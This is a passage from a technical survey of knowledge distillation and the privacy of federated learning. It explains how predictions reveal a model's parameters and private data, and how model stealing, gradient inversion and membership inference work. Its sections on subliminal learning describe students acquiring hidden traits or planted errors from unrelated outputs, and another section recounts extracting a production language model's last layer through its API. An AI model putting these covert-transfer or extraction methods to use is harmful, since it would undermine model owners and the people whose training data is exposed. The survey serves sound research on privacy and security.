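The unique information, Uni, is in the teacher T but not in the student S, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it the knowledge left to distill. The redundant information, Red, is in both, and they call it the transferred knowledge. The teacher doesn't change during distillation, so the sum of the two stays fixed, and Uni shrinks as Red grows. They calculate Uni as the smallest value of I(Y; T | S), the information that T adds about Y once S is known, across all joint distributions of Y, T and S that keep the observed relationships between Y and T and between Y and S.

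Many distillation methods instead maximise the mutual information between teacher and student, I(T; S), which can lead the student to learn the wrong things. In one example, Y is a bit that equals 1 a fifth of the time, and the teacher's representation consists of Y and an unrelated fair coin flip. The student has room for only one bit. Its mutual information with the teacher is 0.72 bits if it copies Y and 1 bit if it copies the coin flip, so a method that maximises I(T; S) would pick the coin flip. The redundant information about Y is 0.72 bits if the student copies Y and zero if it copies the coin flip.

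Subtracting what the student already has, by measuring I(Y; T | S), does not work either. Suppose Y and S are independent fair coin flips, and T records whether they differ. Neither T nor S alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it. The conditional mutual information is 1 bit, which suggests that the teacher has something to teach. The unique information is zero, as it should be for a teacher that cannot predict Y on its own.

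The definitions also apply to predictions. Dissanayake and colleagues prove that applying a fixed function to the teacher's representation never increases the knowledge left to distill. A hard label is a fixed function of the soft label, and the soft label is a fixed function of the network's internal activations, so each step can lose information about the task but cannot add any. In the two-class example, a student with no information about cats and dogs could gain 0.47 bits from the soft labels and 0.27 bits from the hard ones.

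Calculating redundant information for a real network is hard, so their training method maximises a lower bound on it. In experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and bird photographs, it worked better with uninformative teachers than a method that maximises I(T; S). These experiments used middle-layer activations, which federated distillation does not share.

### Students that don't match their teachers

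A student can learn a great deal from soft labels and still end up quite unlike its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) examined fidelity, the agreement between a student's and a teacher's predictions on new inputs. Students often made very different predictions from their teachers, even when the students were large enough to match them perfectly. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, with ResNet-56 networks as both teacher and student, adding more images from a generative model to the distillation training set increased fidelity but lowered the student's test accuracy. For larger models, where students were still well behind their teachers in accuracy, higher fidelity did go together with better performance.

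Lanzillotta and colleagues found a more extreme case in their experiments with small datasets. On photographs of cars, the teacher was 55.0% accurate, a student trained on its soft labels reached 73.8%, and a student trained on the true labels reached 70.2%. The distilled student was 18.8 points more accurate than its teacher, so the two must have disagreed on at least 18.8% of the test photographs. The student had evidently learned something useful from the teacher without learning to classify cars the way the teacher did.

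Language models show a similar pattern. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared students' answers with their teachers' on mathematical reasoning and instruction following, measuring word overlap and similarity in meaning. Distillation made the answers more similar than ordinary fine-tuning did, but this similarity correlated only weakly with the student's performance.

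A student's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how much of the teacher's knowledge the teacher's predictions have transferred. Under Zhao and Zhu's assumptions, a student with full soft labels copies the teacher exactly on every input it has received but can be arbitrarily wrong on other inputs. A linear teacher, by contrast, can be recovered exactly from enough predictions. Neural networks fall between these extremes, at a point that depends on their architecture, their training and the choice of public inputs.

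### Learning from text without logits

Hard labels can also transfer ability. Shoshani and colleagues' students learned to recognise flowers from hard labels alone, and most recent work on copying language models relies on text. Many commercial interfaces do not expose logits, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes, so a student can only train on the words the teacher produced. People still call this distillation, although Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" is a better description, since the student no longer learns to match a probability distribution.

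Each token in a generated text is a hard label drawn from the teacher's distribution, and learning from such labels is the slowest of Zhao and Zhu's three cases. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a target error of 0.1, their rates imply that a student needs about 500,000 times as many examples as it would with full soft labels. In practice, students need far fewer examples because they have already learned most of the language before they see the teacher's text, and they can solve a problem without matching the teacher's probability for every token.

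Text can also include the steps that lead to an answer, which a single class label cannot. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on text from three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its accuracy from 0.8% to 3.4%, while training that included the commercial models' worked reasoning raised it to 52–55%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, final answers alone raised accuracy from 1.0% to 11.3%, and worked reasoning raised it to only 12.1–16.3%. Text without logits can transfer a lot, but how much depends heavily on the task. It can also be combined with other training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that training on a teacher's text and then using reinforcement learning worked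 better than either method alone.

This kind of copying became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, aimed at abilities such as coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says that rapid advances by such labs depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence for them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that text from leading models is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason,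 but argues that Chinese labs would not slow down much without it. The number of exchanges doesn't settle this, because it measures how much text the companies collected, not how much that text improved their models.

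## How far predictions determine the sender's model

A server in federated distillation receives each client's predictions and can try to work out the model behind them. *Decentralized Learning with Multi-Headed Distillation* measures how much it could find out by the drop in the entropy of the client's parameters. Let θ stand for the client's parameters, p(θ) for the probabilities the server gives to their possible values beforehand, and y₁, …, yₙ for the client's predictions on n public inputs. Bayes' rule gives the server's updated probabilities:

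p(θ | y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

The information revealed is H(θ) − H(θ | y₁, …, yₙ).

The integral is hard to compute because it runs over every possible setting of the parameters θ. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters, and its outputs depend on them in a complicated, non-linear way. The server can easily check one guess at θ by running the model with those parameters and comparing the outputs with the client's predictions, but random sampling doesn't help because almost no random setting would reproduce those predictions.

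The paper's lower bound is H(θ) minus the average log-loss of a model that guesses the weights from the predictions. That loss can't fall below the entropy of the weights given the predictions, so the bound never exceeds the information the predictions reveal about them. A low bound is hard to interpret, though, because the guessing model may be inaccurate. Training that model also requires many trained networks as examples.

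The size of the message limits how much it can reveal about the sender's model. A table of 5,000 × 10 logits at 32 bits each takes up 1.6 million bits and the parameters of ResNet-18 take up 374 million, so the logits can reveal at most 0.4% of the bits in the stored parameters. But the server may not need all of those bits if it has the client's initial parameters, because it then only has to infer how training changed them.

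### Linear models

The formula is easy to evaluate for a classifier with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one logit, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The classifier predicts class A if z ≥ 0 and class B otherwise. Suppose the client's weights are (2, −1), and the server's prior gives equal probability to all 256 pairs of whole numbers from −8 to 7. The entropy of this prior is 8 bits.

For the public input (1, 1), the client sends the logit 1, so the server learns that w₁ + w₂ = 1. Fourteen weight pairs satisfy this equation, leaving 3.8 bits unknown. For the input (1, −1), the client sends 3, so w₁ − w₂ = 3. Only (2, −1) satisfies both equations, so the two logits reveal all 8 bits. If the client had sent hard labels, both would have been "A" and 64 pairs would still fit, so the server would have learned 2 bits.

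The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) would not have been enough, because the second logit is always twice the first. In general, determining the d weights of a linear classifier takes d linearly independent inputs, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. With C classes there are C times as many weights, but each input yields C logits, so d inputs are still enough. If the client sends probabilities instead of logits, the weights are determined only up to an offset common to all classes.

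Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, prove that ordinary distillation finds the same answer. Their student is a linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero and learns from soft labels by gradient descent in very small steps. With n ≥ d random inputs, its weights converge to the teacher's weights w\*. With fewer inputs, they converge to

ŵ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀw\*

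where the columns of X are the inputs. This is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the directions that the inputs cover. If the student in the example sees only (1, 1), it ends up with weights (0.5, 0.5). It gives the right logit for (1, 1), but for (1, −1) its logit is 0 instead of 3, so it gives class A a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.95. Every gradient step is a multiple of some input, so the student never moves in a direction that its inputs lack.

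Phuong and Lampert extend the result to deep linear networks, whose weights are a product of several matrices. The student recovers the product but not the individual matrices, just as you can't identify two numbers from knowing only that they multiply to 6. Other neural networks have a similar ambiguity, since swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. Predictions may therefore determine everything a network does, which is enough for a server that wants a working copy, without determining its parameters.

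### The last layer of a language model

The last layer of a language model is linear, unlike most of the network. It multiplies the hidden state, a list of k numbers that the rest of the network computes, by a matrix with one row for each token, which gives one logit per token. Since k is usually much smaller than the vocabulary, some logits are always fixed linear combinations of others. Suppose a model has three tokens, a hidden state of two numbers, and a last layer with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its third logit is then always the sum of the first two. Someone who sees the logits (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (1, −1, 0) can spot this rule without knowing anything else about the model. From it, they can work out the size of the hidden state, and the last layer up to a change of coordinates.

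In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, from the models' predictions for under $20. They found that the models' hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The interface returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but it let users raise the logits of tokens they chose, so they could move other tokens into the top few and see their log-probabilities too. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and many commercial interfaces now return no logits.

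In federated probe-logit distillation, by contrast, each site uploads its logits for the whole vocabulary. GPT-2-small has a hidden state of 768 numbers, so logits for 2,048 public texts are more than enough to recover the last layer in the same sense. That layer has about 39 million of the model's 124 million parameters. The hub already has the model it sent out, so it would learn only how fine-tuning had changed the layer, and rounding the logits would make the recovery less exact. Because the last layer computes each text's logits from only 768 numbers, the 103 million logits in one upload contain only about 40 million independent numbers. An image classifier with ten classes doesn't leak its last layer in this way, because it has fewer logits than hidden numbers.

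### Recovering labels that only the teacher saw

For networks with non-linear hidden layers, there is no simple count of inputs at which predictions determine the model. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, measured how much of a teacher network a student can recover in practice. They gave random inputs random labels, so that the only way to know an input's label was from what the teacher had memorised. They trained a teacher to memorise n examples, trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for a fraction ρ of them, and tested the student on the rest. A student that had learned nothing about the teacher beyond its own examples would score no better than chance.

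In a small demonstration with three classes, the student was trained on 60% of the examples. On the rest, it scored about 30%, close to chance, when trained on the true labels and about 50% when trained on soft labels.

For linear classifiers with two classes, they could calculate when recovery is complete. The student needs d logits, and it has ρn of them, so it identifies the teacher once

n/d ≥ 1/ρ

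The teacher can memorise at most about 2d random labels, by a theorem of Thomas Cover. If the student sees a fraction ρ = 0.8 of the memorised examples and d = 1,600, the threshold for recovery is n/d = 1.25, or n = 2,000 memorised examples. The student sees 1,600 of them and can work out the labels of the other 400. In the experiment, accuracy on the unseen examples was above chance even at smaller values of n/d and reached 99% at about 1.26. Because the teacher can memorise only about 2d labels, complete recovery is possible only if the student sees at least half of the examples. More classes make recovery easier. In the measurements, the number of examples the student needs stayed roughly proportional to d, while the number the teacher can memorise grew almost in proportion to the number of classes.

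Networks with one non-linear hidden layer behaved less smoothly. With few examples, students memorised the soft labels and also correctly guessed some of the unseen ones. With more examples, they could no longer memorise all their soft labels, and their accuracy fell. With still more, they abruptly began computing the same function as the teacher, and accuracy on seen and unseen examples jumped to 100%. Setting the smallest entries of each soft label to zero reduced accuracy on unseen examples, so even very small probabilities helped students recover the teacher.

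Behrens and Zdeborová also tested small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The teacher trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Networks that learn this task first memorise their training pairs and only much later discover the rule, so stopping early produces a teacher that has mostly memorised. At a temperature of 10, students of such a teacher did better on pairs that only the teacher had seen than on pairs that were new to both models. With enough soft labels, they reached 100% accuracy on the pairs only the teacher had seen. On the pairs new to both, they failed as the teacher did, even though they trained five times as long.

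At a temperature of 0.1, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher, and some students discovered the rule that the teacher had missed. Soft labels at this temperature are almost hard labels, so they mostly pass on the correct answers. At high temperatures, students copied the teacher, including its failures.

The last test used GPT-2 on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random classes. All the students learned roughly 99.5% of the examples they saw.

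| Share of the teacher's examples that the student saw | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would have scored 0.1%. No GPT-2 student recovered the teacher completely, even after Behrens and Zdeborová tried other training settings.

They note that their data were synthetic, that most of their models were small, and that they didn't study teachers that memorise some facts and learn general patterns from others. Their setup also differs from federated distillation, because their students saw soft labels for inputs on which the teacher had trained, while a client sends predictions on public inputs that need not resemble its private ones. This makes no difference for a linear model, because its predictions on any d linearly independent inputs determine it. For GPT-2, the results don't show whether predictions on other text would reveal as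 much.

The GPT-2 teachers and students also shared the same pretrained starting point, and that alone can increase how much a student learns.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's traits from outputs unrelated to them. In their best-known example, a student comes to prefer owls after training on strings of numbers generated by a teacher that prefers owls. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The original model named cats as its favourite animal in 3.1% of responses, compared with 91.1% after training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher and 2.9% after training on numbers from a neutral teacher.

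A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core in a few lines. Training moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. If the move is small, it changes the outputs that the student will see by about JΔ, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student, still at θ₀, takes a gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. That step is proportional to

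JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by Δ gives |JΔ|², which is never negative. The student's step therefore points partly in the direction the teacher moved, unless the teacher's training left the shared outputs unchanged. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step increases the student's preference for them too.

In the example with two weights, suppose both models start at (0, 0) and the teacher moves to (2, −1). For the input (1, 1), the student's step is a multiple of (1, 1), and |JΔ|² is 1. The step also raises the student's logit for (1, 0), an input it was not trained on. The teacher's logit for (1, 0) has risen too.

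A student that starts from different parameters than the teacher has a different Jacobian. For example, its 17th hidden neuron has no particular relation to the teacher's 17th, so the parameter changes that make the student match the teacher's outputs need not resemble the teacher's own changes. Even when both start from the same parameters, the theorem covers only one small step. Zhang and Chen point out that it does not guarantee that a long training run keeps moving the student towards the teacher.

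The simplest demonstration uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Besides its ten digit logits, it has three extra outputs that don't correspond to any class. The teacher trains only on the digits. The student starts from the teacher's initial parameters and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it is never trained on a digit or a digit logit. In 100 runs reported in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026), the student classified an average of 55.3% of real digits correctly, with results ranging from 26% to 76%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

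The three outputs could not have determined the network's parameters. The student matched the teacher's probabilities on 60,000 noise images. Because the three probabilities sum to one, each image provides only two independent numbers, or 120,000 in all, while the network has about 270,000 parameters. The student and teacher started from the same parameters, which supplied much of the missing information.

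Kitkana and Arora also checked that the theorem's mechanism operated over many steps. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed partly in a direction that improved digit classification, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). When they removed this component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before but its accuracy fell to 10.1%, so its ability to classify digits had come from these small components adding up.

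Li and colleagues varied the experiment, using a network with a single hidden layer.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting parameters as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer learns | 73.1% |
| Same start, only the layer for the extra outputs learns | 8.4% |
| Different starting parameters | 9.5% |
| No distillation | 8.4% |

Transfer needed the sender and receiver to start from the same parameters, and it went through the hidden layer, which the digit logits and the extra outputs share. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of extra outputs, then levelled off at about 83%. Noise images worked better than real digits. The proposed explanation is that random pixels exercise more of the network, while pictures of digits vary in fewer ways. This is the same requirement as in the linear case, where the inputs must cover enough directions.

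### When subliminal learning fails

Extra outputs on random noise are an unusually good channel, but clients in federated distillation normally send class logits on ordinary public inputs. Zhang and Chen tested a setup closer to that normal practice. They trained networks to classify both digits and clothes, then continued training the teacher with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the network as it was before the swap and matched only the teacher's digit logits on 5,000 digit images.

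A very narrow network with four hidden neurons passed on about 41% of the teacher's tendency to confuse trousers with sandals. Wider networks passed on less, and convolutional networks, the usual type for images, passed on almost nothing. (The paper's main subject is quantum networks, and these passed on 95%.)

To explain the differences, they calculated the part of the teacher's change that the digit logits make visible:

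Δ_pub = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + λI)⁻¹JΔ

Here λ is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. This is Phuong and Lampert's projection again, with the Jacobian in place of the inputs. For the narrow network, Δ_pub was only about 56% as long as Δ, although the 50,000 digit logits outnumbered the parameters by about 15 to 1. Some parameters, such as the weights that lead only to the clothing outputs, don't affect the digit logits. When the student instead matched six extra outputs on noise, in a network with 128 hidden neurons, the ratio was 97%.

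Transfer also weakens if the teacher's parameters move too far from their starting values. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with extra outputs, students improved at first as this distance grew, then got worse. Over long distances J changes, and many different parameter changes can produce similar outputs.

For language models, researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, and cites experiments in which shuffling or paraphrasing the teacher's data destroyed the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, still found transfer without a shared start, but it was weaker. They taught small Pythia models to prefer an animal, had them generate numbers, and trained other versions of Pythia on the numbers. They counted a transfer when a student gave the animal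 a higher probability than every control student did. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than 5% of runs.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
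| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but without one the effect is usually tiny. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which are different families of models. One reason may be that all these models have learned the same language. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) removed a company's name from the distillation loss and found that the student's probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average. The signal came through related tokens, whose positions relative to one another are similar in separately pretrained models.

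Tang and colleagues also question how fragile the signal is. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared equally often, 40–92% of the transfer survived in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adapters, but Tang and colleagues and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) both observed transfer when students updated all their parameters.

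A prompt could also produce simple traits like a favourite animal, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a student could learn an arbitrary function. A teacher learned to imitate a random neural network with 420 parameters, and a student built on the same base model then trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher, so ordinary text had passed on part of the function.

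This matters more for some federated distillation protocols than for others. FedMD's clients design their own networks, so the server doesn't share a starting point with them. In federated probe-logit distillation, the hub sends every site the same model at the start of each round, which is the most favourable case for subliminal learning. But the experiments above transferred preferences, skills and planted errors, and did not test whether individual training records could be extracted.

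### Copying a client's model over many rounds

A server can also copy a client by plain distillation, without knowing its starting point or its architecture. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* calls its attack AdaMSA, for adaptive model stealing attack. The honest-but-curious server doesn't choose the public data here. It keeps the logits that a client has uploaded in recent rounds and, for each public input, averages them, giving later rounds slightly more weight:

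p̂ = Σₜ t·pᵗ / Σₜ t

The sum covers the latest four rounds. In a run of 30 rounds, the last four get weights of 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.26. The server then trains its own model to match these averages. Logits from different rounds act like the predictions of slightly different models, and their average is a better target than any one of them. Adding a fifth round didn't help.

*Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* tested the attack with ten clients and measured accuracy on the kind of images the clients hold privately, which were either handwriting from the EMNIST dataset or house numbers from SVHN.

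| Private images | Public images | Client's accuracy | Copy from the last round only | AdaMSA copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Same collection | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Handwriting | MNIST digits | 83.0% | 79.4% | 82.7% |
| House numbers | Same collection | 71.1% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 53.6% | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet photographs | 51.1% | 51.2% | 53.5% |

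The copy matched the client even when the public photographs were unrelated to house numbers. Unrelated photographs also made the client 18 to 20 points less accurate, because it learned less from the other clients. The attack also worked when clients held different mixes of classes, and when the client used a larger network, AlexNet (75.3% for the copy and 75.1% for the client).

The paper supports these results with a bound. Let α be the share of public inputs that come from the same source as the private data. For any classifier h,

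|ε_mix(h) − ε_priv(h)| ≤ (1 − α)(½d + λ)

where ε_mix is the classifier's error rate on the public data and ε_priv its error rate on the private data. The distance d, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how easily classifiers can tell the private source from the other public source. The term λ is the smallest total error that any one classifier can achieve on the two sources. If d is 0.6 and λ is 0.05, the two error rates differ by at most 35 points when α is 0, 17.5 points when it is 0.5, and not at all when it is 1. A copy that does well on the public data must then do well on the private data too.

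This bound doesn't explain the results with unrelated data. A network can easily tell house numbers from photographs of animals and vehicles, so d is close to 2, and the bound allows the error rates to differ by 100 points. The bound also has no term for the client's logits, so it can't show how much they reveal. The evidence that AdaMSA works on unrelated data comes only from the experiments.

Those experiments show that the server ends up with a model as good as the client's, but the two models could still differ. In the main tests, every client had a random share of the same data, so a copy that had learned to read house numbers in general would score as well as one that had picked up the quirks of the client's model. On Tiny ImageNet, the copy was 2.4 points more accurate than the client's model, so it can't have been an exact copy. A better test would be to measure how often the two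 models agree, especially on inputs that the client's model handles unusually.

One risk the paper raises is that the server could use a copy of the sender's model to learn more about the private data. Attacks such as membership inference work best with a model to examine, and the server can query its copy as often as it likes.

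## Why predictions usually expose less than parameters

Processing a message cannot add information about its source. If a server builds a copy of a client's model from the client's predictions, the copy therefore cannot contain more information about the client's private data than the predictions did. The predictions are themselves computed from the model's parameters, so they cannot contain more information about that data than the parameters do. This is the main reason to expect predictions to expose less than parameters.

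Let S be the client's private dataset, W its parameters after training on S, and Y its predictions on a fixed public dataset. The client computes Y from W and the public inputs, without using S again. The chain rule for mutual information splits what W and Y together reveal about S in two ways:

I(S; W) + I(S; Y | W) = I(S; Y) + I(S; W | Y)

The term I(S; Y | W) is zero, because anyone who has W can calculate Y. Therefore

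I(S; Y) = I(S; W) − I(S; W | Y)

The last term, I(S; W | Y), is what the parameters would still reveal about the private data to someone who already had the predictions. Mutual information is never negative, so I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; W), which is the data processing inequality.

How much a prediction reveals depends on the public input. Suppose the only secret in the private data is whether a certain patient has a disease. Training gives a two-weight classifier the weights (2, −1) if the patient has it and (−1, 2) if not, so anyone who sees the weights learns the secret. For the public input (1, 1), the logit is 1 in both cases, so the prediction reveals nothing about the patient. For (1, −1), the logit is 3 or −3, so the prediction reveals as much as the weights do.

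The inequality also holds for single records. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) discusses a measure of how much information the weights contain about one training example when all the others are known. Replacing the weights with predictions cannot increase this amount.

Someone with the parameters can run the model on the public inputs and carry out any attack that works on the predictions. They can also run it on other inputs and compute gradients. But the inequality assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. Parameters may contain information that no practical attack can extract, so experiments are needed to show how much the difference matters.

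### The ceiling set by message size

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a network whose weights someone rounds or perturbs after training, and gives a second limit. For predictions, the two limits together are

I(S; Y) ≤ min{I(S; W), I(W; Y)}

The mutual information I(W; Y) can't exceed the length of Y in bits. With 2,000 public inputs, 10 classes and 32 bits per number, a client therefore reveals at most 640,000 bits per round. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 24,576 bits, so one round of predictions is about as long as 26 photographs. If the client has 4,000 photographs, most of their content must stay private.

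This ceiling does not protect any individual, because revealing whether a record was in the training data takes only one bit. The message could encode this for 8,000 candidate records 80 times over. Hard labels would take only about 6,600 bits, but that is still enough to cover about 6,600 candidates.

Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, use a bound that shows how little information an attacker needs. Suppose a record has a 50% chance of being in the training data, and a release reveals at most B nats about the dataset. The probability a that an attacker guesses the record's membership correctly then satisfies

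a ln(2a) + (1 − a) ln(2(1 − a)) ≤ B

for any a of at least one half. A limit of 0.25 nats, about a third of a bit, still allows a success rate of 83.78%. At 0.001 nats the limit on success is about 52%. Once B reaches 0.69 nats, or one bit, the bound allows certainty. A ceiling of 640,000 bits for the whole dataset is therefore no guarantee for any one person in it.

For language models, the limit that upload size places on leakage does not rule out bulk copying of private text. In federated probe-logit distillation, a site uploads 393 MiB of GPT-2 logits, enough to hold about 400 million characters of plain text, which may be more than a small clinic has.

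### Stability

Zhu and colleagues also argue that predictions are more stable than parameters, because a small change in the training data can move the weights a long way while barely changing the outputs. Suppose a model estimates a patient's temperature from two thermometers that nearly always agree. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data almost equally well, so one extra record can move the best fit from near (1, 0) to near (0, 1). For readings of 38.0 and 38.1, the prediction changes only from about 38.0 to about 38.1.

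A small change in the predictions protects a record only if other variation hides the change. An attacker who knew every other record and the exact training procedure could calculate the predictions with and without the record, and even a difference in the last decimal place would then reveal whether it was used. Real attackers don't know the other records, which also affect the predictions, so a change of 0.1 may be lost among larger ones. Parameters also move a long way when the random seed changes, so a large movement does not by itself point to a particular record.

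Stability also depends on the public inputs. If one thermometer is broken and the readings are 38 and 20, the two sets of weights give very different predictions.

*Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023) measured how much one record can change the hard labels that a client sends. It compared a client's labels for 50,000 public clothing images with those the client would have sent after training on each of 100 datasets that differed from its own by one record. The largest difference was about 3,000, or 6% of the labels if each changed label counts once. Randomness in training may explain some of these changes, but the result suggests that predictions are not always as stable as the argument assumes.

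### What gradients give away

Gradients can contain private inputs almost directly. In a linear classifier, the logit for class i is zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a row of weights, x is the input and bᵢ is the bias. At temperature 1, the gradient of the loss is (qᵢ − pᵢ)x for the weights and (qᵢ − pᵢ) for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x.

For example, take an untrained model with three classes and a single training record, x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), labelled "cat". The gradient for the cat weights is (−0.13, −0.60, −0.33) and the gradient for the cat bias is −0.67. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the record, up to rounding.

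With several records, the gradients add up and the division gives a mixture of the records. For deeper networks, attackers therefore use a search called gradient inversion. They start with a random image, compute the gradient it would produce in the known model, and adjust the image until that gradient matches the one the client sent. In parameter averaging, clients send updated parameters instead, but the server knows the starting parameters and can subtract them. After one training step, the difference is the gradient times the learning rate. After many steps, it is a sum of gradients computed at different parameters, which is harder to invert.

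Predictions on public inputs contain no such multiple of a private input, so an observer first has to work out how training changed the parameters. For a linear classifier, if the server knows the starting weights and the client takes one step on one record, predictions on enough independent public inputs determine the update, which reveals the record. No comparable method is known for deep networks.

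Shao, Wu and Zhang (2023), in *Selective Knowledge Sharing for Privacy-Preserving Federated Distillation without A Good Teacher*, reconstructed handwritten digits from both parameters and predictions. The images from parameters were clearer than those from predictions, but the experiment used a different attack for each.

### Membership inference with and without parameters

Whether parameters help an attacker decide if a record was in the training data is a matter of dispute. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the best possible attack under an assumption about training, namely that it produces parameters w with probability

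p(w) ∝ exp(−(1/τ) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ))

Here ℓ(w, zᵢ) is the loss on training record zᵢ, and τ reflects how random training is. Adding a record z to the training data multiplies this expression by exp(−ℓ(w, z)/τ), apart from a constant that does not depend on w. All an attacker needs from the model is therefore its loss on z, which they can calculate from its prediction for z, so having the parameters as well does not help. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites this result as one reason for studying only attacks on outputs.

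Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, does not produce this distribution because its steps do not shrink to zero. In their analysis, the best attack also uses the gradient and curvature of the loss to estimate how far a record would have shifted the parameters and whether that shift agrees with the rest of the data. An attacker needs the parameters to compute the gradient and curvature.

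They tested an attack of this kind on records of shopping purchases. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record not used in training, was 0.703, compared with 0.644 for the best attack on outputs. Guessing gives 0.5. When they allowed 1% false alarms, the parameter attack caught 13.7% of training records and the output attack caught 4.7%. When the model's task was to tell odd digits from even ones, the output attack did better, with an AUC of 0.568 against 0.542. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, since someone with the parameters could have run the output attack too.

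The parameter attack requires knowing every other record in the training set, and performs much worse without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues also gave this knowledge to an attack on outputs, using a smaller version of the shopping data. The output attack reached 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the parameter attack, so access to the parameters seems to help even when both attacks know the other records.

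*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) gives a simpler comparison, in which the attacker examines the same trained model through either its outputs or its gradients on the candidate record. Gradients help show whether the record was used in training, because training makes them smaller for the records it uses.

| Data and model | Attack accuracy from outputs | Attack accuracy from gradients |
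|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Shopping purchases | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Access to parameters helped the attacker in every case, by 1 to 7 percentage points. But in all these experiments, an attacker who saw only outputs could still run the model on the candidate record. In federated distillation with a fixed public dataset, the server gets predictions only for public inputs. Much of the protection against membership inference therefore probably comes from the server being unable to run the model on private records, and less from hiding the parameters.

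Even that protection is incomplete. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) inferred whether records were in the training data without querying the model on any training record. They instead queried it on other inputs whose predictions the training data strongly influenced.

### Comparing attacks on the two schemes

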